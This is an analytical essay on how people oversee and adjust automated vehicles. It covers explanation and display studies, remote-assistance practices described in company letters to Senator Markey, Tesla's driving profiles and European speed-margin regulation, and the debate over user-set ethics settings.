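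The "Inform" button is a simple control for a trade-off, since it makes the car more cautious but usually makes the trip longer. The explanations didn't include how much longer, or whether slowing down made the ride any safer. On the third ride, participants pressed the two buttons about seven times on average, although the car did something unusual only five times. Avgousti treats more presses as a sign of less trust, and considers them unnecessary because the car could handle every event itself. But someone who presses "Inform" may just prefer a slower ride. An experiment on whether people intervene correctly would have to separate such preferences from mistaken attempts to prevent a collision.

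### Noticing bad advice

*The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, measured whether explanations help people reject a wrong decision. Seventeen people directed a simulated self-driving car through an unfamiliar city. The car stopped at every intersection, suggested a direction and explained its suggestion. Participants could see their destination on a small map but not the obstacles that blocked some streets, so they had good reason to rely on the advice.

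After the first practice task, 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong. Participants knew that this could happen and that an irrelevant reason, such as "We should turn left because it's near noon," meant the suggestion was wrong. The explanation was a sentence, a decision tree with the relevant branches highlighted, or a heat map over the objects in view. Each explanation gave reasons for one direction without comparing it with the others.

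People liked sentences best, then heat maps, then decision trees. Sentences also did well at helping people reject bad advice. The preference for heat maps over decision trees is less reassuring, because heat maps were the only form that did significantly worse than sentences on this measure.

Sentences may have had an advantage partly because of how the experiment marked errors. A sentence can name the time of day, while a heat map can only highlight things in the picture. The experiment tested how well people notice a known warning sign in each form of explanation, which is easier than judging whether the car's reasoning is sound. On a real road, a wrong suggestion may come with a sensible reason.

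Five participants did best with a form of explanation other than sentences, three more did as well with another form as with sentences, and several did worst with the form they liked most. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that explanations need to be personalised. They may be right, but each person completed only about three tasks with each form, so one unlucky guess could change which form looked best for them. The results do show that asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to find the one that helps them most.

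Drivers may also intervene better if the display shows when the automation is uncertain. Omeiza and colleagues cite an experiment by Kunze and co-workers in which signaling uncertainty at the edge of the driver's vision reduced workload and improved takeovers. Such a signal shows the driver when to pay attention but not which objective is at stake. This limited information suits a driver with only a second or two to act.

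### More information on the display

If an explanation helps, a display with more information might help more. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) began with a workshop in which people designed an interface for an autonomous car. One of the two resulting designs was as sparse as a satellite navigation screen, and the other showed everything the car was processing and what it would do next. As the paper describes them, neither design showed the options that the car had rejected.

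In the main study, 206 licensed drivers each saw one of the two displays in a series of computer-generated still images. In one story, another car cut in dangerously on a motorway. In the other, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. At three points in each story, participants chose what they would do, from letting the car drive on to taking over.

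The amount of information displayed made no significant difference to how much control people left to the car, but its effect may have depended on how alert they were before the other car cut in. Among people who had been relaxed, 34 percent took over with the fuller display and 20 percent with the sparse one. Among those who had already been alert, 33 percent took over with the fuller display and 52 percent with the sparse one. These differences nearly cancel out. Calculated from the published percentages, 38 percent of all participants took over with the fuller display and 36 percent with the sparse one.

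A full display might warn relaxed drivers and reassure alert ones. But the subgroups were so small that chance could also explain both differences, and the paper doesn't classify any takeover as right or wrong.

The situation affected whether participants took over much more than the display did. About 37 percent took over after the other car cut in on the motorway, but only about 12 percent after the unexplained slowdown on the suburban street. Three quarters of those who took over on the motorway kept control in the next scene, while half of those who took over on the suburban street gave back at least some control once they could see the school. Seeing the cause may have had the same effect as an explanation, but only 24 people had taken over on the suburban street, and the greater danger on the motorway could also explain the difference.

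### Designing a display from ratings

The experiments described so far compared a few fixed designs, but a display can have far more variants than this approach can test, and people disagree about which is best. Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation uses one person's ratings to search among these variants. OptiCarVis, a method that Jansen, Colley and co-workers published in 2025, applies it to a windscreen display that can show what the car has detected, its predictions of how other road users will move and its planned path. Sixteen settings control which of these elements appear, how transparent they are and, for some, how large.

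The search goes through these steps:

1. The person takes a short simulated ride with one design of the display.
2. They rate it on several qualities, such as perceived safety, trust and mental effort.
3. A statistical model uses all the ratings so far to predict the ratings of untried designs, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
4. The software picks the design that seems most worth trying next, and the cycle repeats.
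5. At the end, it returns the designs that are Pareto-optimal among those tested.

Step 4 needs a rule for comparing designs on several qualities at once. Susak, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ProVoice*, use a version of the following one, adapted to noisy ratings:

α(x) = E[ V(P ∪ {f(x)}) − V(P) ]

P is the set of ratings so far, f(x) stands for the unknown ratings of a new design x, and E is the average over the model's probability distribution for those unknown ratings. V is the hypervolume, the size of the region of ratings that at least one tested design equals or beats. This size is an area when designs are rated on two qualities.

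In an invented example, a passenger rates designs from 0 to 10 for perceived safety and for ease of reading. Design A scores 8 and 3, and design B scores 4 and 7. Together they cover an area of 8 × 3 + 4 × 7 − 4 × 3 = 40, where the last term removes the overlap. A new design C that scored 6 on both would raise the area to 46. If the model predicts a 50% chance of those scores and no gain otherwise, the expected gain α is 3. A small variation on A that was certain to score 8.2 and 3 would add only 0.6, so the software tries C. The software therefore tries uncertain designs when the possible gain is large enough.

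The trade-offs in this search are between qualities of the display. The software doesn't change how the car weighs risk against time, and the display shows the car's perceptions and plans but not the options it rejected. Someone still has to choose among the Pareto-optimal designs, as users of the Adverb Palette chose among paths.

### Whether a good design stays good

Colley and colleagues tested OptiCarVis online over three days with 74 people in the United States. On the first day, some participants saw no display, some saw the average of eight experts' designs, and some made their own design. The rest went through OptiCarVis's search, which started from random designs, from the experts' design or from one of their own. The search took 10 or 15 rides of 33 seconds each. Everyone then rated a three-minute ride on a new route.

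The search that started from random designs received the best ratings. Its participants rated trust, predictability, perceived safety and satisfaction higher than people who saw the experts' design, and perceived safety and satisfaction higher than people who had made their own. Familiarity may account for part of the difference, because the random-start participants had taken 15 practice rides and the other two groups had taken none. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because people whose search started from an existing design had taken 10 practice rides and did not reliably rate their displays higher than the groups without practice did.

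After the first day, Colley and colleagues randomly split everyone who had a display into two groups. One group kept the same design, while the software adjusted the other group's design once a day using the previous day's ratings. The table gives the average ratings of the group with daily adjustments. The last column shows whether the two groups' ratings changed in significantly different ways over the three days.

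| Rating | Scale | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Different course from the unchanged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | 1 to 20 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Perceived safety | −3 to 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Usefulness | 1 to 7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 | Yes |
| Satisfaction | 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Visual appeal | 1 to 7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Trust | 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 | No |
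| Predictability | 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 | No |

Colley and colleagues conclude that continued optimisation improved all seven measures, but their data do not establish this for trust and predictability. The group with daily adjustments rated both significantly higher on average over the three days, but that average includes the first day, before the two groups received different treatment.

It is also doubtful that better designs caused the other gains. The software made only one adjustment a day to 16 settings, so it had little chance to improve on a search that had already used 10 or 15 ratings. People may have liked the display more because something about it was new. Colley and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the benefit, since mental effort, perceived safety and usefulness changed mainly between the first and second days. A third group whose displays changed slightly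 at random would help separate the effect of novelty from the effect of better design.

In the group with unchanged designs, perceived safety stayed about the same over the three days, but usefulness and visual appeal fell. A design that looks best after half an hour of testing may therefore not be the one a person would choose two days later.

It is unclear whether the search would have settled on a stable design. In the group with daily adjustments, the designs kept changing and still differed from person to person. But the records of the settings are incomplete for some participants, so Colley and colleagues treat this analysis as preliminary. The most direct test of stability would be to repeat the full search on a later day and see whether the same person arrives at the same design, but nobody did this.

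Repetition also complicates the results of *ProVoice*, which used the same kind of search to adjust a voice assistant. In virtual reality, 19 people drove a car themselves while the assistant offered to reroute them to a parking space. The search adjusted the volume of its alerts, the transparency of a symbol, the glow of the interior lighting and, in one condition, how much the assistant did without asking. Over successive rounds, people found the assistant less demanding, more predictable and more useful. However, they repeated the same journey in every round and both conditions used the search, so even an assistant that never changed might have seemed more predictable by the end.

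A search that optimises for trust and perceived safety also does not reward displays for revealing the car's mistakes. Passengers may well feel safer with a display that hides that the car failed to detect a cyclist than with one that shows it. OptiCarVis measures only what people report, and Colley and colleagues recommend also measuring actual safety, situational awareness and takeover performance. One such measure could be how often people accept bad advice, as in the Georgia Tech study.

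### From a simulator to a real ride

People's ratings don't predict their actions well, even in a simulator. In the Delft study, participants who trusted the car more pressed the buttons slightly less, but the correlation was only −0.28 in each group and not significant. In the Oxford study, participants were supposed to press the button when they felt unsafe, but the correlation between perceived safety and button presses was −0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. A display that raises trust by half a point on a questionnaire may therefore have almost no effect on how often people brake.

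Responses to still images are weaker evidence than responses to a simulated ride. In the study by Tanevska and colleagues, participants had no car approaching them and, as far as the paper describes, no time limit. The 37 percent who chose to take over on the motorway stated an intention, and some would have been too slow on a real road. The comparison between the two displays is more informative than the percentage, because both groups answered under the same conditions.

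A headset adds surroundings and timing, but passengers still don't feel the car move. Omeiza and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator was less realistic than real driving or a simulator that moves. Passengers who feel the car brake hard may need an explanation more, and a wrong one may worry them more. People who ride in the same car every day may worry less, because they may learn that it brakes correctly even when its explanation misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist. Frequent, obvious errors probably make passengers anxious on real roads too, but the effect could be larger or smaller than in the simulator.

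Studies in real vehicles support the simulator results about what people like. Passengers studied by Kim and co-workers wanted explanations mainly in critical situations. Colley and colleagues cite on-road studies by Kim and by Flohr and their co-workers in which displays of what the car had detected and planned made it seem more useful and improved the experience. These studies provide less evidence about whether people intervene correctly, which is hard to test on a public road because the car would have to make mistakes.

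Trade-offs between risk and time are especially difficult to study in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt or arrive late. Researchers could make saving time matter by letting participants leave as soon as they finish the simulated trip, or by paying them for the seconds they save. The risk would have to stay artificial, such as a deduction from their payment after a simulated conflict. This could test whether people understand the trade-off between time and risk, but not how much danger they would accept on their own commute.

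## Interfaces for remote operators

When a driverless taxi's software can't interpret a scene, there may be nobody in the car to consult. Companies therefore employ remote operators, who use a console to respond to queries from the car. These operators are trained for the work, but they haven't seen what happened before they joined, and they don't know the preferences of the passengers they act for.

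### Driving, assisting and supervising

In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes. In remote assistance, the vehicle sends a question and the person responds with information or advice, but the vehicle stays in control. In fleet supervision, the person oversees many vehicles at once and decides, for example, how many should be in service.

| Form | What the person can change | Time to act |
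|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steering, speed and braking | Fractions of a second, continuously |
| Remote assistance | What the car takes to be true, its lane or path, or whether a proposed plan goes ahead | A few seconds while the car waits or keeps driving |
| Fleet supervision | The number of cars in service, their destinations, and the crews sent to stranded cars | Probably minutes |

Much of the public information about current practice comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked about their remote operators. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) states that staff at Aurora, a truck company, can only give information or advice. Six of the seven companies rule out remote driving in normal service.

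Tesla is the exception. According to its letter, an operator may drive one of its robotaxis as a last resort, starting at or near a standstill, at up to 10 mph. The speed limit matters because the operator sees a delayed picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car covers 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 4 metres at 30 mph.

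Low speed reduces the damage from collisions but doesn't prevent them. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* relays the news site Electrek's analysis of Tesla's reports to the US road safety regulator. The cars hit a parked SUV, a dumpster, a tree stump, a metal fence and a construction barrier. The speeds the article gives range from 0.4 to 9 mph. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. Operators also take over only where the software has already failed, so they drive in harder places than average.

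The boundary between driving and assisting is less clear than the definitions suggest. An agent who never touches the steering can still determine what the car does if the car acts on the agent's answer. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road. Waymo says in its letter that nobody has used the tool outside training. It also cites a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which checked whether the agents' work counted as assistance and found that it followed the industry's guidance. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the company has remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators.

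### A request from start to finish

In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a car approaches roadworks with an unusual arrangement of cones and contacts an agent because it can't determine which lane they close. According to Waymo's letter, the car may also send a request as an extra check when it could confidently proceed. Motional's robotaxis typically come to a safe stop before they request help.

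The software then selects a question (for the cones, which lane is closed) and matches it with an available agent who holds the right certificate. The simplest requests are to check whether someone is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean, and the hardest are to provide a path around an obstacle.

The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the console also shows the car's planned actions. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request.

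Waymo's agents can answer a question sent by the car, tell it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex scenes, draw a path for it. Agents at Motional and at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, can approve the car's plan or suggest another.

Finally, the car checks the answer against its sensor data and decides whether to act on it. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. A video cited in Waymo's letter shows a car holding back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

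The car keeps planning while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If no answer comes, Aurora's trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo puts the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", most of which the agent spends looking and deciding. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, or about 0.3 and 0.5 seconds for the round trip. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres in half a second but 25 metres in five seconds, so an answer about a moving cyclist goes out of date mainly while the agent is thinking. Remote assistance works better for facts that stay true for a while, such as which lane the cones close.

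A trade-off is worth sending to a remote operator only if the answer could save more time than the request takes. In the junction example used earlier, edging forward saves five seconds compared with stopping, so a request that took eight seconds would lose more time than edging could save. A request makes sense when the car would otherwise be stuck for much longer, such as behind a delivery van blocking the lane.

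### Asking for approval

The 2021 Nissan application by Wray and colleagues treats asking as one of the actions the car's planner compares. In its example, the car approaches an intersection that two cyclists are crossing. The car has objectives for risk, preferred behaviour and time. The slack, or permitted loss, is 0.2 between risk and time and 0.5 between preferred behaviour and time.

The planner also uses a competence measure, a learned probability that the car will succeed or fail at an action. This probability enters the model's transitions, so an action the car often gets wrong leads to bad states more often and scores worse. Here, the car's competence at going is low. Both "go" and "ask approval" meet the limit for preferred behaviour, but only "ask approval" also meets the limit for risk, so the car asks, whereas it would go without the competence measure.

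As an invented example, suppose the planner's basic model estimates the risk of going at 0.05, which the slack of 0.2 allows. The car then turns out to get into a conflict in 30 of every 100 attempts in similar scenes. The estimate rises to 0.3, so the planner rejects going.

An operator's approval reduces risk only if the operator can tell the 30 bad cases from the 70 good ones, because approval doesn't make the car any better at crossing. If the operator refuses 27 of the bad cases and approves everything else, three conflicts remain, a risk of 0.03 per request. If the operator approves every request, the risk returns to 0.3. The operator has to catch at least 10 of the 30 bad cases to keep the risk within the slack. A planner that assumes a perfect operator will therefore underestimate the risk of asking. It needs a second competence measure, for the operator, which the application doesn't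 include.

It also does not specify who gives the approval, describing the person only as "a user". A passenger can look out of the window, while a remote operator can rewind the video and has probably seen similar scenes in other cars.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still extended. There was no crash, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

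All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this case casts doubt on that. The doubt is justified, but more so for agents' answers to factual questions than for the paths they suggest. A car can check a suggested path with its own sensors and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way. It has less to check a factual answer against, because it asked the question when it was unsure.

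The car did have some evidence that the signals were active, however, because it had stopped for the bus. Suppose its software was 90 percent sure that they were active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, a "No" should lower the car's estimate to about 32 percent. That is still far too high to drive past children, but a car that treats the answer as certain would proceed. The investigators have not reported how Waymo's software weighed the reply.

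The Markey report also raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection had delayed the pictures. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, and Waymo's staff without US licences are in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second would matter little because the bus was standing still. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the agent replied, which may have made the scene look like ordinary traffic, but this too is a guess.

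The agent changed the planner's belief but could not change its priorities. The question did not indicate what the car would do if the agent answered "No", or how much it would lose by waiting. The car was empty, so waiting would not have delayed anyone on board. An agent who knew both facts would have had good reason to look again.

### One operator, many vehicles

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of its agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo assigns each request to an agent from a shared pool rather than having agents watch particular cars. Tesla's letter describes a similar queue. Zoox's operators also monitor the fleet, and if they become too busy, the company can bring in more staff, pass requests to another centre or take robotaxis out of service.

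A pool uses staff efficiently, but each agent has to understand a new scene without prior context. Someone who supervises the same five cars all morning may already know that one of them has been waiting behind a van for a minute. In a pool, the console has to supply that history, partly through the rewind function.

The staffing figures are weak evidence that the cars rarely need help, though they are sometimes read that way. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week. Waymo's cars make about 400,000 trips a week, so that is enough for up to 106 seconds of help per trip. The true figure must be lower, since agents also spend time waiting and handling collisions, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often operators help.

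Delays vary between companies as well. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected these figures in follow-up correspondence and from the letters:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not given |
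| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The report treats the spread as a safety problem and notes that no federal standard sets a limit. Markey's office has promised a bill to set one. Remote driving clearly needs such a limit, but when a car is stationary and its operator needs several seconds to answer, a limit on the total time or a rule that answers expire when the scene changes would address more of the danger.

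*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) tested a console in a laboratory with potential users, who handled routine requests with and without a second task. The second task made them significantly slower to complete a request but not to react to it. Average workload never rose above the middle of the scale.

This is encouraging for routine requests, and the authors conclude that the console is feasible. But an average in the middle of the scale can hide short periods of overload, and a second task in a laboratory is only a rough substitute for a second car with passengers. The difference between the two times suggests that extra load slows people while they work out an answer, after they have noticed the request, and a more complicated screen could do the same.

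Those periods are likely to come when many cars need help at once. If a power cut switched off a city's traffic lights and 700 cars sent requests at the same time, 70 agents would each have ten to answer. The last car would wait 100 seconds if each answer took 10 seconds, and 200 seconds if each took 20.

### Whether operators see the trade-off

The companies say operators see the road, the car's view of it and, in some systems, a proposed path or action. They don't mention showing the risk of a path, the time it saves or the options the car rejected. The companies withhold many details as trade secrets, so some consoles may show more.

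An operator who chooses a path for a vehicle may also be making a trade-off that the path doesn't show. Motional describes an agent who tells a car to make two lane changes around a congested pick-up area instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. The passenger gets there sooner, but the car has to change lanes in dense traffic. The agent has to judge both the time saved and the lane changes from the video.

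Showing the trade-off could help an operator notice that the car is weighing its objectives wrongly or has left something out. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car away. Standing still usually carries little risk for the car and its passengers, but here it delayed help for others. If a console showed that the car was waiting in order to keep enough clearance around itself, an operator who saw the ambulance could object at once. The operator would also need a way to get the car moving, and sending advice that the car may reject gives only weak control.

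The first objection to showing a comparison is that it takes time. Suppose it adds five seconds to each request and cuts serious wrong answers from two per 1,000 requests to one. Vehicles across the fleet would then wait a total of 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, for each error avoided. That delay would be worthwhile for requests about school buses but not for questions about a dirty seat.

The risk estimates may also mislead operators, because the car requests help when the model that produces them is uncertain. If the software has misclassified an active school bus as parked, it will report that passing carries almost no risk, and an operator who trusts that number may look less carefully at the picture. Operators who have to judge whether the car is right are better served by being told the consequences of their answer. For example, the message "If you answer no, the car will pass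 the bus. Waiting delays no passenger" contains no risk estimate and takes a few seconds to read.

Routine approval is harder to prevent. An operator who has approved a hundred sensible plans will tend to approve the next one, and may click past a column of figures without reading it. Working conditions may add to this. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's have a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. In their letters, Waymo says it measures agents by correctness and handling time, and Motional says it tracks how long requests take to resolve. Measuring speed gives operators a reason to prefer the quick answer, whatever the car's ranking of objectives. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certificate after a mistake, which gives agents a reason to take care, though only over mistakes that someone detects.

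Companies could find out which effect is stronger with material they already have. Waymo trains its agents on recordings of real events. It could add recordings in which the proposed plan serves the wrong objective, show the trade-off to half of the agents, and measure how many bad plans each group approves and how long each group takes to approve good ones.

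## Which trade-offs users may change, and who answers for them

Some drivers can already change how their car trades off time against caution. The best-known control is in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads while the driver watches and stays legally responsible. In the United States, drivers choose one of five driving profiles with a scroll button on the steering wheel. Regulators in America and Europe have questioned how far that choice should be allowed to go, mostly out of concern for people outside the car.

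### From rolling stops to "Mad Max"

Tesla introduced its first three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, in 2021. The owners' website Not a Tesla App reported that the profiles changed the car's following distance and acceleration, among other things. Tesla also told drivers on screen that in Average and Assertive the car might perform rolling stops, passing a stop sign slowly without halting.

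The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, objected to the function, and in February 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed it with a software update. The cars had rolled only through all-way stops, at up to 5.6 mph, on roads with limits of 30 mph or less, and only when they detected no relevant moving road user nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes. A full stop gives some protection even to a person the car has failed to detect. In that case, the car's estimate that rolling through saves a few seconds at almost no risk is wrong. After the recall, the profiles could no longer change how the car handled stop signs, and nobody had to show that the average risk was high to bring that about.

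The five current profiles date from October 2025. The table combines descriptions from the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual with the release notes in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* (2025).

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | That of the slower lanes | Few lane changes |
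| Standard | Normal, matched to the traffic | No description |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent changes than Hurry |

The manual gives no speed, following distance, risk or time saved for any profile. It says the car also uses posted limits, the speed of other vehicles and data from other Teslas, so the same profile can produce different speeds on the same road. A chosen profile carries over to the next trip. Sloth is now the default. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) welcomed the change because many first-time users are alarmed when the car exceeds the limit.

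Before October 2025, the scroll button in Teslas set a maximum speed offset. Drivers have asked for a speed setting back, but Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has refused and called it an "anti-pattern", according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 in *车主诉求被拒！特斯拉砍掉FSD最高速度设置* (2026). A driver can check a number against a road sign but can't check the "Hurry" profile that way, though Tesla has a reasonable case that one fixed number suits changing traffic badly. No profile guarantees that the car will both obey the speed limit and change lanes normally. Police still ticket the driver, as TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reports.

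When NHTSA asked Tesla for information about Mad Max mode in October 2025, it too called the person behind the wheel "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). The agency did not order Tesla to withdraw the mode. Earlier that month, it had opened a wider investigation of 2.9 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A count of violations doesn't show whether the faster profiles cause more of them, because the count also depends on how far people drive in each profile.

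### The speed margin in Europe

In Europe, Tesla offers two functions instead of these profiles, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). Speed Offset lets the driver set a margin above the legal limit, and Contextual Max Speed adapts the car's speed to the traffic. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026, and several other countries then accepted the Dutch approval.

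The Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla removed the software's ability to speed. It argued that software that exceeds speed limits systematically undermines both the law and the safety gains people expect from automation. Estonian and Danish officials pointed out that the driver remains responsible. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*, Tesla responds that the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

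The Danish and Estonian point settles who pays the fine, but Sweden was asking whether a maker may build a car that speeds on request. Making the driver liable doesn't answer that, because a fine after a crash doesn't protect the pedestrian. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, went further in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) and called the function unlawful. The Finnish authority Traficom noted that the contextual setting also departs from current legislation.

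In November 2026, RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the maximum margin over the speed limit fell from 50 to 10 percent, and that the margin now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car. Other speed-related functions are off by default. Germany had made the 10 percent cap a condition of its support. The return to zero may matter as much as the cap, because drivers now have to choose to speed on each trip. In the United States, a driver who picks Mad Max on a motorway may still have it on months later, on a school street.

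Ten countries allowed the system by then. Lautier, in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, reports that Sweden still wanted no margin and that France objected to speeding in towns. At the start of December, ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for the EU vote. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reported at the same time that the European Commission had confirmed further conditions.

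### Cars that offer less choice

Other companies let people adjust less. General Motors' Super Cruise, which also needs a supervising driver, lets the driver set the speed and choose one of three following gaps. Ordinary adaptive cruise control has long offered both settings, and each changes one thing the driver can see. A Waymo passenger can set the temperature and ask the car to pull over, but the company decides how assertively the car drives. A passenger who gets carsick can't ask for gentler braking, though nobody can blame the passenger for the car's speed either.

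Tesla usually holds the driver responsible, but its robotaxis have no driver. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate a petition's claims that they speed in active school zones. The agency estimates that the fleet has about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The evidence is thin so far. UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition* lists three videos and four incidents, with no crash or injury. If the claims are true, Tesla will have to answer for the speeding itself.

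### Who saves the time and who bears the risk

The old European margin allowed a car to drive at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, which saves its passengers 40 seconds per kilometre. Suppose a child steps out 13.3 metres ahead, and the car takes one second to react and brakes at 7 m/s² (all invented values). At 30 km/h the car stops just in time, but at 45 km/h it hits the child at about 43 km/h. The new 10 percent margin allows 33 km/h, which saves 11 seconds per kilometre, and the car still hits the child at about 18 km/h. This difference is a practical safety reason for Sweden's demand for a margin of zero. The strongest argument for a small margin comes from faster roads, where a car much slower than the traffic provokes others to overtake.

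The same split appears at the junction used earlier, where the car goes if the weight on risk is 5 and stops if it is 100. Suppose a conflict would be as bad for the cyclist as 95 seconds of delay, and as bad for the passenger as 5 seconds. (Realistic figures would be far higher, as would realistic weights.) A passenger who counts only their own harm will choose a weight of 5, and the car will go. Counting the harm to both people gives a weight of 100, and the car will stop. The passenger who chose 5 stated their preference correctly, but the cyclist had no say. Better explanations can't correct this, because a selfish passenger who understands the trade-off will still choose 5.

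A cap on the setting also does not prevent errors elsewhere in the software. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group found FSD exceeding the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels, and trying to pass cyclists where the law forbids it. If the car misread the limit, it would have been speeding even with the margin set to zero.

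### The ethical knob

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about user settings mainly for crashes the car can no longer avoid. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose a control that runs from altruistic (favouring other people) through impartial to egoistic (favouring the passengers). They argue largely from the law. Many legal systems excuse a driver who, in an emergency, saves their own life at someone else's expense, but a programmer who makes the same choice months earlier, in no danger, has a much weaker claim to that excuse. Contissa and colleagues would therefore let the passenger, whose life is at stake, make the choice and have the manufacturer carry it out.

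Such a knob could give the passenger's life a weight k between 0 and 1 and everyone else's a weight of 1 − k. Suppose swerving kills the passenger with a probability of 0.3 and staying on course kills a pedestrian with a probability of 0.5. The car swerves if 0.3k is less than 0.5(1 − k), or equivalently if k is less than 0.625. It therefore swerves at the impartial setting of 0.5 and at mildly egoistic settings between 0.5 and 0.625.

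In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, Gogoll and Müller (2017) reply that free choice would leave everyone worse off, including the egoists. The table illustrates their reasoning with invented figures for one person's yearly risk of dying, per million.

| | All other cars impartial | All other cars selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Own car impartial | 4 | 7 |
| Own car selfish | 3 | 6 |

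Choosing the selfish setting lowers a person's own risk by 1, whatever others choose. But if everyone chooses it, each person faces a risk of 6 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a single compulsory setting that minimises total harm lowers everyone's risk from 6 to 4. It also benefits people who would choose the impartial setting on principle, because selfish users can no longer exploit them.

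Gogoll and Müller's argument depends on people choosing selfishly, and some evidence suggests they would. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that survey participants approved of cars that sacrifice a passenger to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. The study also supports an objection to the argument, because participants were less willing to buy a car if the law imposed the sacrificing rule. A compulsory setting could therefore lead to more deaths if it kept people driving more dangerous cars themselves. This is a reason to compare those deaths with the lives the setting would save, but survey answers about imagined crashes are a poor basis for the comparison.

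The objection that the state shouldn't settle a contested moral question for everyone is a weak defense of the knob when the choice puts a stranger's life at risk. The legal argument also has a gap, since a passenger who sets the knob at home decides as calmly as the programmer did. For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics and forbids giving people inside the car priority over those outside, which rules out the egoistic end of the knob.

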